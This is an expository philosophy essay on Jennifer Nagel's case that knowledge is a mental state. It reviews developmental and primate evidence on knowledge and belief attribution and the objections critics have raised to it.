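# Jennifer Nagel's argument that knowledge is a mental state

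## The dispute over knowledge and the shape of Nagel's argument

Philosophers disagree about whether knowing something is a mental state. Jennifer Nagel, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argued in *Knowledge as a Mental State* (2013) that it is one in its own right, drawing much of her evidence from psychology. Believing that a shop is open is a mental state, but knowing it seems to take more, because nobody can know that the shop is open unless it is, and that is a fact about the shop. For this reason, most philosophers conclude that knowledge is only partly mental.

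Nagel starts from a difference in how psychologists and philosophers classify knowledge. Since the late 1970s the two groups have worked together on mindreading, also called theory of mind by psychologists, which is the ordinary capacity to attribute mental states to others and so explain and predict what they do. Both groups tend to explain "mental state" by listing examples, and their lists nearly match. Both include beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, perceptions, pain and hunger. Psychologists also include knowledge without hesitation, but almost all philosophers leave it out, although Plato and Locke counted it as a mental state.

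The best-known exception among living philosophers is Timothy Williamson of Oxford, whose book *Knowledge and Its Limits* appeared in 2000. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, recalls giving a talk on the subject in New Mexico in 1994. One philosopher exclaimed that if Williamson were right, it would be time to give up philosophy. A professor of English literature, who had come out of loyalty to Williamson's father, seemed to find it obvious that knowing is a mental state and to wonder why the claim was controversial.

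### Truth, error and the false-belief task

For philosophers, the obstacle to counting knowledge as a mental state is that only truths can be known. Linguists call a verb factive when a sentence using it implies the clause that follows the verb. For example, "Maria knows that the bridge is closed" implies that the bridge is closed, whereas "Maria thinks that the bridge is closed" does not. Williamson and Nagel also apply the term to the states these verbs describe. A factive state is an attitude one can have only to truths, such as knowing, seeing or remembering that something is so. Believing, hoping and conjecturing are non-factive, because one can have these attitudes to falsehoods.

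Psychologists use the false-belief task to test whether a child understands belief. In the version Nagel describes, Sally sees an object in a round box and leaves, and Andrew moves it to a square box while she is away. The child is asked where Sally will expect to find the object when she comes back, and passes by answering "in the round box". Sally has to be mistaken because, if she had stayed and watched, a child could answer correctly by reporting where the object is, without thinking about Sally at all. A knowledge-ignorance task is less demanding, since the child only has to say whether Sally knows where the object is.

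### The composite view

Most philosophers who do not count knowledge as a mental state think it is a composite of belief, which is mental, and conditions that are not mental, above all the truth of what one believes. Nagel compares this to homicide, in the sense that excludes involuntary manslaughter. Homicide in this sense requires an intention to kill, but it also requires a death, which is not a mental event, so homicide as a whole is not a mental event either.

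The view also suits the way philosophers usually explain action, by pairing a belief with a desire. Janet wants to make a call and reaches into her handbag for her phone. She may know the phone is there, or a skilled pickpocket may have just taken it, so that she merely believes it is there. She reaches into the bag either way. Her belief and desire explain her action in both cases, so knowledge seems to add nothing to the explanation.

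Philosophers once generally took knowledge to be true belief plus justification. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a short paper with counterexamples. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job himself, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief was justified and true, but it was not knowledge.

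Ichikawa and Jenkins (2015), in *On Putting Knowledge ‘First’*, trace the repairs that followed. One was to require that the belief not rest on any falsehood. Carl Ginet's fake-barn case challenges this requirement. A driver looks at the one real barn in a district full of barn fronts and relies on no false premise, yet still seems not to know that it is a barn. Alvin Goldman proposed requiring a causal link between the fact and the belief, and later a reliable method of forming the belief. These proposals met further counterexamples. In 1994 Linda Zagzebski published a general method for constructing counterexamples to any definition of the form "justified true belief plus X" where X is logically independent of truth. The method starts with a case in which the belief is justified and X holds but the belief is false, then changes the case so that the belief is true by luck. The belief then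 meets the definition, although intuitively it is not knowledge.

The record of failed definitions counts against the composite view but does not refute it, though Williamson calls the effort a "degenerating research programme". Zagzebski's recipe does not work against definitions whose extra condition already guarantees truth (though those tend to presuppose knowledge), and a thing can have parts that nobody has managed to list. Williamson also concedes that the difficulty of defining "know" gives knowledge no special standing, since he expected words like "cause" and "mean" to resist definition too. Anyone who wants to treat knowledge as more basic than belief therefore needs a positive reason.

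### Williamson's position

On Williamson's knowledge-first view, knowing is the most general factive mental state. Seeing or remembering that it is raining is a more specific way of knowing that it is raining. Williamson accepts the orthodox view that whoever knows something also believes it, but he denies that this makes belief a part of knowledge. Nagel compares this to the way many primates can recognize their own kind without a concept of a mammal, even though any animal of the same species as a primate must be a mammal. Williamson treats belief as the derivative state, writing that "believing p is, roughly, treating p as if one knew p".

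The remaining worry is that knowledge depends on the outside world. An American who knew in April 1865 that Lincoln was President stopped knowing it when Lincoln died, before the news reached her and with nothing changed in her head. It may seem that a state of mind cannot end that way. Williamson answers that beliefs also depend on surroundings. If tigers had never evolved but another species that looked just like them had, people internally just like us would say "There are tigers", and their belief would be about that other species. If what people believe can depend on the environment, Williamson sees no good motive for insisting that their attitude to it cannot, though he allows that it would be consistent to accept the first dependence and reject the second.

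Williamson also needs to show that knowledge explains something about action that belief does not. His example is a burglar who spends hours searching a house for a gemstone, at growing risk of discovery. The burglar's persistence makes sense if he knew the stone was in the house. If he had only a true belief that it was there, say because someone had told him falsely that it was under the bed, he would probably have looked under the bed and left. P. D. Magnus and Jonathan Cohen reply that a rational belief that is likely to survive scrutiny explains the persistence just as well. Nagel doubts that anyone has an intuitive notion of such a belief except as a rough description of knowledge. Still, she grants that it is not immediately obvious which side explains action better, and she turns to psychology for independent evidence.

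Williamson mentioned that psychology only in a footnote in his book, but by 2022 he was discussing it at length and crediting Nagel. He now holds that people assume by default that others know whatever relevant facts are in plain view, and focus on tracking exceptions. Maintaining one map of the world with the other knowers marked on it takes far less effort than maintaining a separate map for each person. Ignorance can also be easier to detect than the absence of belief. Someone who knows that Tom did not eat the banana can tell at once that nobody knows he did, but not whether anybody believes he did. Williamson does not think this settles the philosophical question. He writes that a distinction could be basic to mindreading but not to a more scientific epistemology, though he thinks the efficiency of thinking in terms of knowledge counts against that.

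### Whether the dispute is about words

The two disciplines disagree so sharply that they may be using words differently, so Nagel addresses that possibility first. Both seem to mean much the same thing by "mental state", since their lists of mental states agree except on knowledge, and both hold that what people do depends on such states.

Psychologists who study confidence write about the "accuracy of knowledge", meaning the share of a subject's answers that are right, whereas for philosophers knowledge is always accurate. Nagel takes the psychologists' usage as shorthand for what people think they know, and notes that they distinguish this from knowledge more carefully when the two might be confused. Some psychologists also use "belief" and "false belief" interchangeably. She thinks this is a by-product of their experiments, since the easiest way to set up a belief that isn't knowledge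 is to make it false. A few still write that knowledge means justified true belief, decades after Gettier published counterexamples to that definition.

Nagel answers by giving more weight to what psychologists count as knowledge than to how they define it. The standard examples in both philosophy and psychology are perception in good conditions, sound inference, memory and appropriate testimony. When a philosopher's definition meets a counterexample, we say that he is wrong about knowledge, not that he has changed the subject. She asks for the same charity towards psychologists and towards small children, who for a while say that a lucky guesser "knows" which box holds the treat. Likewise, the Romans referred to gold as *aurum* without knowing its atomic number or being especially good at telling it from its look-alikes.

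Nagel claims only to shift the burden of proof, and she does that. But the loose definitions she excuses also count against her. She quotes the psychologists Karen Bartsch and Henry Wellman, who describe adults as using "know" for a belief that they feel to be justified or assume to be true. That is close to a composite view. Psychologists may well have put knowledge on their list of mental states without asking whether it is *purely* mental, which is the question the comparison with homicide raises. Their classification is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the argument has to rest on how people attribute knowledge. Loose definitions could weaken that evidence too. Antilici, in *Knowledge First*, a defence of the traditional approach, warns that developmental psychologists sometimes use "knowledge" interchangeably with "true belief". A test that does not distinguish the two cannot show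 that a child has the stricter notion.

### The argument in steps

Nagel does not number her premises. In order, they come to this:

1. Philosophers and psychologists mean the same things by "knowledge" and "mental state", so their dispute is substantive and at least one side is mistaken.
2. If people built the concept of knowledge out of the concept of belief, nobody could recognize knowledge without being able to recognize belief.
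3. Children recognize knowledge before they recognize belief, and some apes seem to recognize knowledge without recognizing belief at all.
4. So in mindreading people treat knowledge as a mental state in its own right.
5. Mindreading explains and predicts conduct well, so its categories deserve trust.
6. So knowledge is a mental state.

The second and third steps form a single argument. If the concept of knowledge contained the concept of belief, children would have to be able to recognize belief before they could recognize knowledge, or at the same time. But the ability to recognize belief comes later, so the concept of knowledge does not contain the concept of belief. Nagel qualifies the prediction about order with "arguably". Antilici notes that a stricter version, which requires children to acquire the concept of belief first, fails if both concepts are innate, since they could then appear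 together even though one is part of the other. He mainly objects to the evidence, because he thinks young children may fail false-belief tasks for reasons unrelated to their grasp of belief.

Even if both steps hold, they establish only a negative conclusion. Many concepts, such as being taller than someone, do not include belief and are not concepts of mental states. The fourth step also requires that people use knowledge, as they use desire, to explain what an agent does next. Nagel thinks both people and chimpanzees do this. An animal that can combine what a rival knows with what the rival wants can predict the rival's behavior in unfamiliar situations.

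The inference from the fifth step to the sixth is less strict than it looks in the list. Nagel says that anyone with a "generally non-skeptical attitude towards intuitive mindreading" should regard the thesis as well confirmed. She is offering support for a theory, so an objection here would weaken that support without showing that knowledge is not a mental state.

### Three senses of priority

"Knowledge comes before belief" can mean several things, and Nagel defends more than one of them. The developmental claim is that children recognize knowledge before they recognize belief. The dependence claim is that working out what others believe depends on working out what they know. On this account, we expect Sally to look in the round box because she would have known the object was there if nothing unusual had happened. The composition claim is that knowledge is not composed of belief and other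 parts. Ichikawa and Jenkins divide this claim in two, since it can concern either the concept of knowledge or knowledge itself.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Most children crawl before they talk, for example, but talking does not depend on crawling. Jerry Fodor held that concepts expressed by a single word generally have no parts. If he was right, the concept of knowledge does not contain the concept of belief, but the reason is not specific to knowledge and does not settle which of the two concepts children acquire first.

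Critics therefore object to different parts of the argument. Antilici disputes the claim about development, arguing that the data are fully compatible with children acquiring the concept of belief first. Ichikawa and Jenkins do not reject any of the claims outright, but they see no obvious way to infer what knowledge is made of from how people represent it. Butterfill (2013), in *What Does Knowledge Explain?*, a commentary on Nagel's paper, disputes the claim about dependence. He allows that knowledge may well be a mental state, but suggests defending the idea another way, by appeal to the interlocking roles of knowledge and intention in planning and practical reasoning. Those roles, he proposes, may explain why both are so hard to reduce to belief and desire.

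## Evidence from children and apes that knowledge is recognized before belief

The third step in Nagel's argument is that children recognize knowledge before they recognize belief, and that some apes seem to recognize only knowledge. Experiments bear more directly on this step than on any other. Nagel draws on children's speech, their answers to questions about someone who has left the room, and the behavior of chimpanzees competing for food.

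### What children say

Karen Bartsch and Henry Wellman searched more than 200,000 spontaneous utterances by English-speaking children up to the age of six. Nagel reports that "know" was the main verb in 70% of the children's epistemic claims (roughly, claims about what somebody knows or thinks), and "think" in 26%. Children learning Mandarin and Cantonese also use a word for knowing earlier and more often than a word for thinking. Until about four, children tend to treat "think" as if it were factive, but some produce sentences like "I thought there wasn't any socks, but when I looked, I saw them" early in their third year.

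David Rose (2015), in *Belief is Prior to Knowledge*, went back to the studies behind these claims. He points out that the 70% and 26% count every use of the two verbs, whether or not the child was talking about anyone's state of mind. They therefore include "I don't know", which makes up much early use of "know" and which small children often say as a set phrase. Shatz, Wellman and Silber, who mainly followed one boy called Abe, found that the first verb he used for a mental state was "think", at two years and eight months, followed by "know" two months later. But Abe used "think" in this way only three times, so his case proves little.

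Rose also reprints Bartsch and Wellman's dates for when four children first contrasted a false belief with the facts and when they first mentioned how somebody came to know something. He considers the dates inconclusive because there are so few of the earliest examples. But three of the children mentioned a source of knowledge first, by five to seven months, and only Abe contrasted a false belief with the facts first, so any support the dates provide is for Nagel's view.

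How often people use a word is weaker evidence. Rose observes that people may well talk about houses more often than about bricks, but that this would not show that the concept of a house comes first or has no parts.

Word learning also depends on how easily a listener can tell what a word refers to. In one experiment that Nagel describes, adults watched silent clips of mothers with infants and guessed which word the mother said when a beep sounded. After six clips, they identified 45% of the common nouns and 15% of the common verbs, but nobody identified "think" or "know". Children may therefore have both concepts well before they have either word.

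Mistakes make mental states easier to notice. Papafragou and colleagues showed people a scene in which a woman reading a newspaper lifts a teapot towards her mouth because someone has moved her cup. When asked what a mother watching such scenes might say, children used verbs like "know" and "think" more than three times as often as for matched scenes in which nothing went wrong. Nagel suggests that we expect others to act knowledgeably and find it remarkable when they do not. If that is right, counting the verbs children use is a poor way to find out which states they recognize, because people don't comment on the most ordinary cases of knowledge.

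### The domino box

Hogrefe, Wimmer and Perner (1986) tested understanding more directly. They gave pairs of children a familiar domino box with picture dominoes inside, then sent one child out of the room. The other child watched someone replace the dominoes with something new, and then answered two questions in random order. Does the absent child know what is in the box now, or does he not know? And if we ask him what is in the box, what will he say? Nagel gives the share of correct answers at each age:

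| Age | Whether he knows | What he will say | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | 6% | 33 points |
| 4 | 81% | 44% | 37 points |
| 5 | 88% | 76% | 12 points |

Nagel argues that if people judged whether someone knows something by first attributing a belief and then checking whether it is true, the ability to recognize knowledge should not develop before the ability to recognize belief.

Perner himself later objected that the knowledge question is easier to get right by chance. It has two possible answers, so a child who guesses will be right half the time, while a child who guesses what someone will say is in the box will hardly ever be right.

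The objection is strongest for three-year-olds. Only 39% of them answered the knowledge question correctly, fewer than the 50% expected from guessing, so as a group they show no sign of recognizing ignorance. If every four-year-old who did not understand the question guessed, then 62% understood it and half of the remaining 38% guessed correctly, which cuts the gap from 37 points to 18. The same correction for five-year-olds lowers 88% to 76%, and the gap disappears.

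That correction is probably too severe, because young children tend to credit other people with too much knowledge rather than guess at random. This would explain why the three-year-olds scored below chance. A child who says "he knows" by default would not get any answers right by luck in this experiment. Among four-year-olds, the gap remains whether we assume that children who fail guess at random or that they say "he knows" by default.

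For a fuller reply, Nagel refers to a 2004 meta-analysis by Wellman and Liu, which found knowledge-ignorance tasks easier overall than false-belief tasks. Pooling studies does not by itself remove an advantage they all share, so it also matters that children still have trouble with false belief when they only have to choose between two pictures of what the other person has in mind. However, Rose notes that the false-belief questions were easier in some of the studies Wellman and Liu analyzed, including work by Sullivan and Winner with children of about three and a half.

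A child might also understand belief and still give the wrong answer. Antilici calls this objection to the third step the competence-performance challenge. Siegal and Beattie suspected that three-year-olds hear "Where will Sally look for her marble?" as a question about where she must look to find it. When they asked where Sally would look *first*, most three-year-olds answered correctly. Setoh and colleagues removed the object from the scene and gave children practice at answering "where" questions. Children of two and a half then passed, and a second research group has since replicated the result.

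A defender can reply that an easier knowledge question might also lower the age at which children show an understanding of knowledge, but that claim would need evidence. For now, the ages in the domino-box study do not establish when children acquire the two concepts.

### Chimpanzees competing for food

Studies of apes avoid some of these problems because they don't involve asking questions. The early results were discouraging. Chimpanzees begged from trainers who wore blindfolds or had buckets over their heads as readily as from trainers who could see them. They also followed pointing by a trainer who had been absent when the food was hidden as readily as pointing by the trainer who had hidden it.

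Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) tested chimpanzees in competition instead, since subordinates do not challenge dominants for food. A subordinate watched someone hide food while a dominant either watched too or did not. The experimenters then released both animals, giving the subordinate a short head start so that it could not just react to what the dominant did. Nagel reports that subordinates went for the food more readily when the dominant had not seen where it was. Subordinates might have regarded any food that a dominant had seen as tainted or dangerous, so the experimenters also swapped in a different dominant. The subordinate then stopped avoiding the food, which suggests that it was keeping track of who had seen what. Call and Tomasello had earlier denied that apes grasp mental states, but in 2008, after reviewing this and other work, they concluded that chimpanzees understand that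 others "see, hear and know things".

Povinelli and Vonk proposed an explanation without mindreading, in which the subordinate has learned only a behavior rule: a dominant will go for food that has recently been in its line of sight. Nagel answers that anyone allowed to invent such rules after the fact can explain away any mindreading, including that of adult humans. She grants that the mindreading explanation is also complex, since it posits a capacity that links knowledge, goals and action. But it becomes the simpler explanation as the range of situations grows, because an ape that recognizes knowing and wanting does not need a new rule for each outward sign of them.

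Her sharper answer relies on what apes fail to do. Kaminski and colleagues (2008) and others found that apes failed false-belief tasks but passed closely matched knowledge-ignorance tasks with the same apparatus. In one kind of test, two chimpanzees or bonobos see a reward go into a container, and someone moves the reward to another container while one of them is away. The ape that stayed does not seem to expect the other to return to the old container, even when it would gain by doing so. Fletcher and Carruthers, whom Nagel cites, easily wrote a rule for this case: a competitor who was absent when the food moved will go to where the food used to be. That rule is no more complicated than the one Povinelli and Vonk proposed. If apes just learn rules, it is hard to see why they would learn one and not the other.

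This answer depends on those failures, and later work has complicated them. In 2016 Krupenye, Kano and colleagues tracked the eye movements of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watching films in which a person misses a crucial change and then comes back to search for a target. The apes tended to look first at the place where the person would mistakenly expect to find it. In a 2019 follow-up, they did so if they had learned from their own experience that a barrier in the film was opaque, but not if they had learned that an identical-looking barrier was see-through. That difference is hard to explain if the apes were only following a rule about visible behavior.

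So the claim that apes consistently fail false-belief tasks now needs qualification. Nagel can still point out that apes have failed several tasks in which they had to choose or compete. But in 2017 David Buttelmann and colleagues reported that great apes distinguished true from false beliefs in a helping task, which measured what the apes did rather than where they looked. Human three-year-olds also pass some false-belief tasks and fail others, and many psychologists take their successes as a sign of some early grasp of belief.

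In 2025 Townrow and Krupenye reported a test of whether bonobos respond to a partner's ignorance in a cooperative setting, where chimpanzees had done badly before. Three bonobos could point out a hidden treat to a human partner, who would then hand it over. They pointed more often and more quickly when the partner had not seen where the treat went. This strengthens the evidence that apes respond to ignorance, but it does not show whether they track knowledge or belief, because a partner who didn't see the treat hidden neither knows nor has any belief about where it is.

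Gavin Foster (2026), in *The Pluralistic Evolution of Factive Mindreading*, objects to the idea that a general ability to track knowledge evolved early, because most species face narrow problems that a narrow ability would solve with fewer resources. For example, western scrub jays wait to hide food until potential thieves have left or are distracted, or move it later if a thief was watching. This is good evidence that they track whether another bird knows *where* something is, but there is no evidence that they track whether another bird knows *why* something happens, and it is hard to see how doing so would help them.

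Ring-tailed lemurs respond to what others can see but not to what others can hear. Apes seem to do better, although the evidence is mixed. Foster cites a 2006 study in which chimpanzees concealed sounds as well as sights, while Nagel cites a 2008 study suggesting that chimpanzees may fail tests of knowledge gained by hearing.

Foster disputes the assumption that apes recognize the same general state that humans call knowledge, but he does not argue that belief came first. Nagel partly anticipates him, saying that chimpanzees need not have a sophisticated understanding of knowledge or recognize it across a great range of situations. Even a narrow ability could show that recognizing knowledge does not require a grasp of belief, but it gives less support to the claim that knowledge in general is a basic category of mindreading.

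### Infants and the replication problem

Butterfill argues that Nagel uses the developmental evidence selectively and that further findings give a more complex picture of how children come to track knowledge and belief. Critics object most strongly that her 2013 paper mentions research on infants only in passing. In a later blog post, *Knowledge and true belief*, Nagel explains that she had feared discussing this research would "add 20 pages and end inconclusively".

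Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) started this wave of research by testing 15-month-olds, using the fact that infants look longer at events they do not expect. In the version Antilici describes, a woman puts a toy watermelon slice in a green box, and while she is away it moves into a yellow one. The infants looked longer when she came back and reached into the yellow box, where the toy was, as if they had expected her to be mistaken. Later studies reported similar sensitivity in infants aged six or seven months.

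Buttelmann and colleagues (2009) tested whether 18-month-olds would act on such an understanding. An adult who had not seen her toy being moved to a second box struggled to open the first, and infants helped by pointing to or reaching for the box that now held the toy.

Replications have had mixed results. Powell and colleagues (2018) failed twice to reproduce Onishi and Baillargeon's finding. They did reproduce the helping result, but argued that infants could help in this way by noticing that the adult did not know where her toy was. Priewasser and colleagues supported this reading by adding a third box. When the adult tried to open it, most infants still reached for the box with the toy in it. Infants who thought she believed her toy was in the first box should have concluded that she wanted something else from the third.

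Antilici shows that the evidence is more mixed than defenders of the knowledge-first view infer when they say that the evidence for early knowledge attribution holds up and the evidence for early belief attribution does not. Two other attempts to reproduce the helping result failed, and Priewasser's team reproduced it when the adult was mistaken but not when she knew where the toy was. But a 2019 meta-analysis by Barone and colleagues found that infants passed looking-time tests of false belief more often than they failed them, although the results varied widely and publication bias remained a worry. Knudsen and Liszkowski also found that 18-month-olds treated error and ignorance differently. When an adult wrongly thought her toy was in one of two containers, infants warned her about unpleasant contents mainly by pointing to that container. When she did not know where the toy was, they pointed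 to both.

The infant research has not established that children recognize beliefs early, but it leaves Nagel unable to say with confidence when they start to. She might discount it by explaining the infants' behavior more simply. Butterfill and Apperly, in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (2013), argue that someone could track others' perceptions, knowledge and beliefs, within limits, without representing those states as such. But the same kind of explanation applies to apparent recognition of knowledge. Levy, in *The Priority of Intentional Action*, credits Butterfill and Aidan McGlynn with the point that one can hardly interpret the false-belief studies this cautiously while reading more into very similar studies of knowledge.

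In the blog post, Nagel makes a different argument. Even if concepts of both knowledge and belief are innate, she says, infants still have to learn who knows and believes what. In the standard experiments, the false belief that infants supposedly attribute to an agent always starts from something the agent knew or saw. That may well be right, but it concerns how belief attribution works, not which concept appears first.

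### Beliefs that differ without being false

Rose makes the boldest challenge, claiming that children recognize belief before knowledge. He accepts that they usually pass knowledge-ignorance tasks before false-belief tasks, but thinks that false-belief tasks are too demanding a test of whether children understand belief. He thinks a fairer test is whether a child understands that people can hold different beliefs and act on them. In the diverse-belief task, a child guesses which of two places a lost cat is in, hears that Linda thinks it is in the other one, and says where Linda will look, without ever learning where the cat is.

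Wellman and Liu found that children who passed this task averaged three years and nine months. The average was four years and six months for the knowledge-ignorance task and four years and eleven months for false belief. The same order appeared in Australian children, in autistic children and in a study that followed individual children over time. But Chinese children passed the knowledge-ignorance task first, as did Iranian children in a study that Antilici cites.

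Rose attributes the Chinese result to conversation at home, because Chinese parents talk more about knowing and American parents more about thinking. Deaf children born into hearing families hear or see much less conversation about the mind, so he uses them to find the order that emerges with little such talk. They develop later but in the American order, which he takes to be the natural one. The inference is shaky, since these children still grow up surrounded by a language and culture that favor talk of thinking, so their exposure is reduced but not neutral.

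The tasks also differ in how much the child must infer. In the diverse-belief task the experimenter tells the child what Linda thinks, whereas in the knowledge task the child must infer that someone doesn't know what is in a drawer because she has never looked inside. Westra and Carruthers have suggested that a child might even take "Linda thinks the cat is in the garden" as a hint that the cat is there. Rose is right that a child who fails a false-belief task may still have a notion of belief, but his evidence does not show that children have this notion before they have a notion of knowledge.

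### What it takes to recognize knowledge

Antilici also uses the diverse-belief task in objecting to a double standard. Psychologists who think children acquire the concept of belief at about four usually reason that a child who cannot see how someone might get things wrong does not understand that minds represent the world. But knowledge is also a way of representing the world, so by that reasoning a three-year-old lacks the concept of knowledge as well as the concept of belief.

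Nagel responded in a 2017 paper by proposing a lower requirement for having the concept of knowledge. A child can have the concept if she understands that people's pictures of the world differ, and that someone else's picture may be incomplete without being wrong. Antilici replies that children who pass the diverse-belief task seem to meet the same requirement for belief. To maintain that children recognize knowledge before belief, Nagel needs a reason to discount that task. The best one available is probably that the experimenter tells the child what the other person believes.

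Even passing a knowledge-ignorance task does not show exactly what the child has recognized. Someone who has never looked inside a drawer doesn't know what is in it, but usually has no belief about its contents either. A child who says "she doesn't know" might mean only that the person has no idea, or no true idea, of what is inside. Levy reports another suggestion, from Perner and Roessler, that young children may confuse knowing with being set to succeed.

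To separate these readings, an experiment needs a case of true belief without knowledge. Fabricius and colleagues told children about Maxi, who leaves his chocolate in a green cupboard. While he is out, his sister takes it out, eats a piece and happens to put the rest back in the same place. Maxi's belief is still true, but partly by luck. Children of four and a half did badly when asked about him, and defenders of the knowledge-first view took this as a sign that they could attribute knowledge but not mere true belief. Antilici points to a companion task in which the owner watched the move and so knew where the object was. Five-year-olds did no better on that task, so luck did not cause their confusion. Other experimenters think the question is so trivial that older children suspect a trick. When these experimenters added a second character who had missed the move, four- and six-year-olds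 answered above chance.

Butterfill raises a separate problem that better experiments on young children would not solve. As Levy quotes him, an early capacity to represent knowledge does not entail that people's representation of it "is not eventually a composite involving representation of belief". A child might begin with a simple notion of knowing and later replace it with one built on belief. Butterfill is therefore disputing the inference drawn from the third step, not the step itself. Nagel mentions that adults still use "know" more often than "think" (the eighth and twelfth most common verbs in English), but frequency does not show that the concept has stayed the same.

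Uncertainty about when children recognize knowledge undermines the case for either order, so Antilici does not claim that the evidence favors belief. He proposes a test based on Williamson's burglar, who keeps searching because he knows the stone is in the house. If children expect someone who knows to persist longer than someone who has only a justified true belief, they must be distinguishing the two. The test would work only if knowledge really does make people persist longer than justified true belief does, which Williamson's critics deny.

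## How we work out what others believe from what they know

Nagel holds that people work out what someone believes by starting from what that person knows. Her claim does not rest on the ages at which children pass tests. In *Factive and non-factive mental state attribution*, Nagel (2017) develops the idea without taking a side on whether infants attribute beliefs.

### Too many candidate beliefs

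Adults find Sally's case so easy that they may not notice it needs explaining. In *Mindreading is an Asynchronous Joint Activity*, Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2025) show the difficulty with a similar story, in which Maxi's mother moves his chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is out. Most people expect him to look in the blue one. But Maxi might know that his mother prefers to keep food in the green one, or he might have an agreement with her, or some odd beliefs about how objects behave. He might even think that the chocolate is in the blue cupboard every day except Thursdays. Nothing we have seen him do rules any of this out. We settle on one answer because of how the story is told, and everyday life rarely narrows the options this much.

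Having the concept of belief does not explain how anyone works out which particular belief to attribute to someone else. False beliefs are especially hard to identify, because an observer cannot discover them just by looking at the facts.

### What Sally keeps when she stops knowing

Nagel argues that we base the beliefs we attribute to an agent on something the agent knew, or would ordinarily know. When Sally watches an object go into a round box, an observer takes her to know that it is there. The observer can easily see that she is facing the box and that nothing blocks her view. After she leaves the room, she no longer sees the object, but the observer still takes her to know where it is. Nagel thinks knowledge is worth attributing because it persists in this way. If it ended whenever someone looked away, an observer could do as well by tracking lines of sight.

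Then Andrew moves the object to the square box. Sally can no longer know that it is in the round box, because it isn't, and she does not know that it is in the square box, because she did not see the move. An observer who can recognize only knowledge and ignorance cannot predict where she will look. Nagel calls belief "a shadow or after-effect of knowing". An observer who can recognize belief takes Sally to have kept her tendency to act as she did when she knew, and so expects her to reach into the round box.

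She finds the same pattern in the other standard tasks:

| Task | What the agent knows | What she does not know | Belief attributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved object | Where the object was | That someone moved it | It is still there |
| Misleading package | That this is a candy box | What is inside it | It contains candy |
| False report | What the speaker said | That it is untrue | What the speaker said |

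The pattern also holds in a more complicated experiment by Song and Baillargeon. Infants of 14 and a half months watched a person repeatedly choose a doll with long blue hair over a toy skunk. While she was away, the doll was put in a plain box and the skunk in a box with a tuft of blue hair sticking out. When she came back, the infants looked longer if she reached for the plain box, as if they expected the tuft to fool her. The researchers concluded that the infants attributed to her a "false perception" of the tuft as part of the doll. Nagel points out that the infants could do this only if they first judged that she saw the tuft, which really was there.

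This greatly reduces the number of candidate beliefs, but not to one. If Maxi knows that his mother usually puts food in the green cupboard, he could guess the right answer from that, and an observer still has to judge whether he will think of it. Apperly and his co-authors make a similar point about rules of thumb such as "whoever is told something knows it", which fail if the speaker is joking or the listener does not hear. Nagel explains where the candidate beliefs come from better than she explains how we choose among them.

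A rival explanation starts from belief. Sally came to believe the object was in the round box when she saw it go in, and nothing has changed her mind since. We can predict the same search from this without mentioning knowledge. To defend the claim about dependence, Nagel has to show that observers start by attributing knowledge rather than a belief that happens to be true.

### Accurate or factive

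Baillargeon and her colleagues divide the states that observers attribute into accurate and inaccurate ones. They group knowledge with true belief and treat false belief as a special kind of state that is harder to attribute. Nagel instead divides the states into factive and non-factive ones, which separates knowledge from both true and false belief. On her view, Sally's belief that the object is in the round box is the same state before and after Andrew moves the object, and only its truth changes. It is hard to attribute because it is a belief, whether or not it is true.

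Nagel finds two kinds of case that the division by accuracy leaves out. In the first, the observer attributes a belief but can't tell whether it is accurate, as in "he thinks that the box contains cereal, but I'm not sure if he's right". In the second, the other person knows more than the observer. If you can see into a box and I can't, I can judge that you know what is in it without knowing myself. In English we can say that someone "knows where the ball is" but not that she "thinks where the ball is", and Nagel reports that the same contrast appears across languages.

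Chimpanzees may also be able to recognize that someone knows where something is. In a 2009 study by Krachun and colleagues, chimpanzees saw a human competitor watch food go into one of two containers, but could not see which one. The containers then changed places in view of both. When the human reached for one, the chimpanzees chose the same one more often than chance would predict. They had a reason to follow her if they thought she knew where the food was, but not if they thought only that she had some belief about it. When the containers changed places without her seeing, she reached for the wrong one, and the chimpanzees failed to switch to the other.

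Starting from belief, Ágnes Kovács has proposed that observers open a "belief file" for the other person and leave its content blank. Nagel notes that Kovács herself describes such cases as recognizing that another person "knows where the object is". A blank file would also need a guarantee that whatever belongs in it is true, which comes close to marking it as knowledge. Nagel makes a related objection to Peter Carruthers, who suggests that infants attribute what they see to other people as something those people think. She argues that recording it only as a belief would discard the information that it is true, which children would then have to recover before they could talk about knowledge.

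Nagel also has an explanation of why knowledge is easier to attribute than belief. A factive verb such as "know" usually implies that the clause after it is true, even in a denial or a question, as in "Carla doesn't know that the ball was moved" or "Does Carla know that the ball was moved?" Nagel takes this to show that we normally judge what people know against facts we already accept. To attribute knowledge, an observer only has to work out which of these facts the other person has taken in, whereas a belief could be true or false.

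### Why a lucky true belief is hard to track

The two divisions lead to different predictions about mere true belief. If accuracy is what makes a state easy to attribute, mere true belief should be about as easy to attribute as knowledge. If Nagel is right, it should be about as hard to attribute as false belief.

Kaminski and colleagues tested this as part of their 2008 study of chimpanzees. Two chimpanzees competed for a good piece of food, which both had seen go into one of three containers. A fourth container held a poorer piece as a fallback. Someone then either lifted the good food and put it back or moved it to a different container, while one chimpanzee, the competitor, either watched or had its view blocked. The competitor chose first, out of the other's sight, so the second chimpanzee had to work out what it had probably taken.

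Chimpanzees went for the good food more often when the competitor had not seen the last step, in which the food was lifted and either put back or moved to a new place. They did so equally in both cases. But a competitor that missed the food being lifted and put back still has a true belief about where it is, and will probably take it. Six-year-old children allowed for this, while chimpanzees treated the competitor as simply ignorant in both cases.

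*Actual Knowledge*, by the cognitive scientist Jonathan Phillips and colleagues, describes a neater version with monkeys, published by Horschler, Santos and MacLean in 2019. The monkeys watched a person see fruit go into one of two containers before a screen blocked the person's view. Then either the fruit moved out of the container and back in, or the container moved off the fruit and back over it. Everything ended up where the person had last seen it. When only the container had moved, the monkeys still expected her to reach for the fruit, but when the fruit had moved, they had no expectation about where she would reach.

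These results are strong evidence against the monkeys tracking whether the person's belief was true, since it was true in both versions. They are weaker evidence that monkeys have a notion of knowledge, because monkeys might simply link a person to an object she has seen and drop the link when the object moves without her seeing it.

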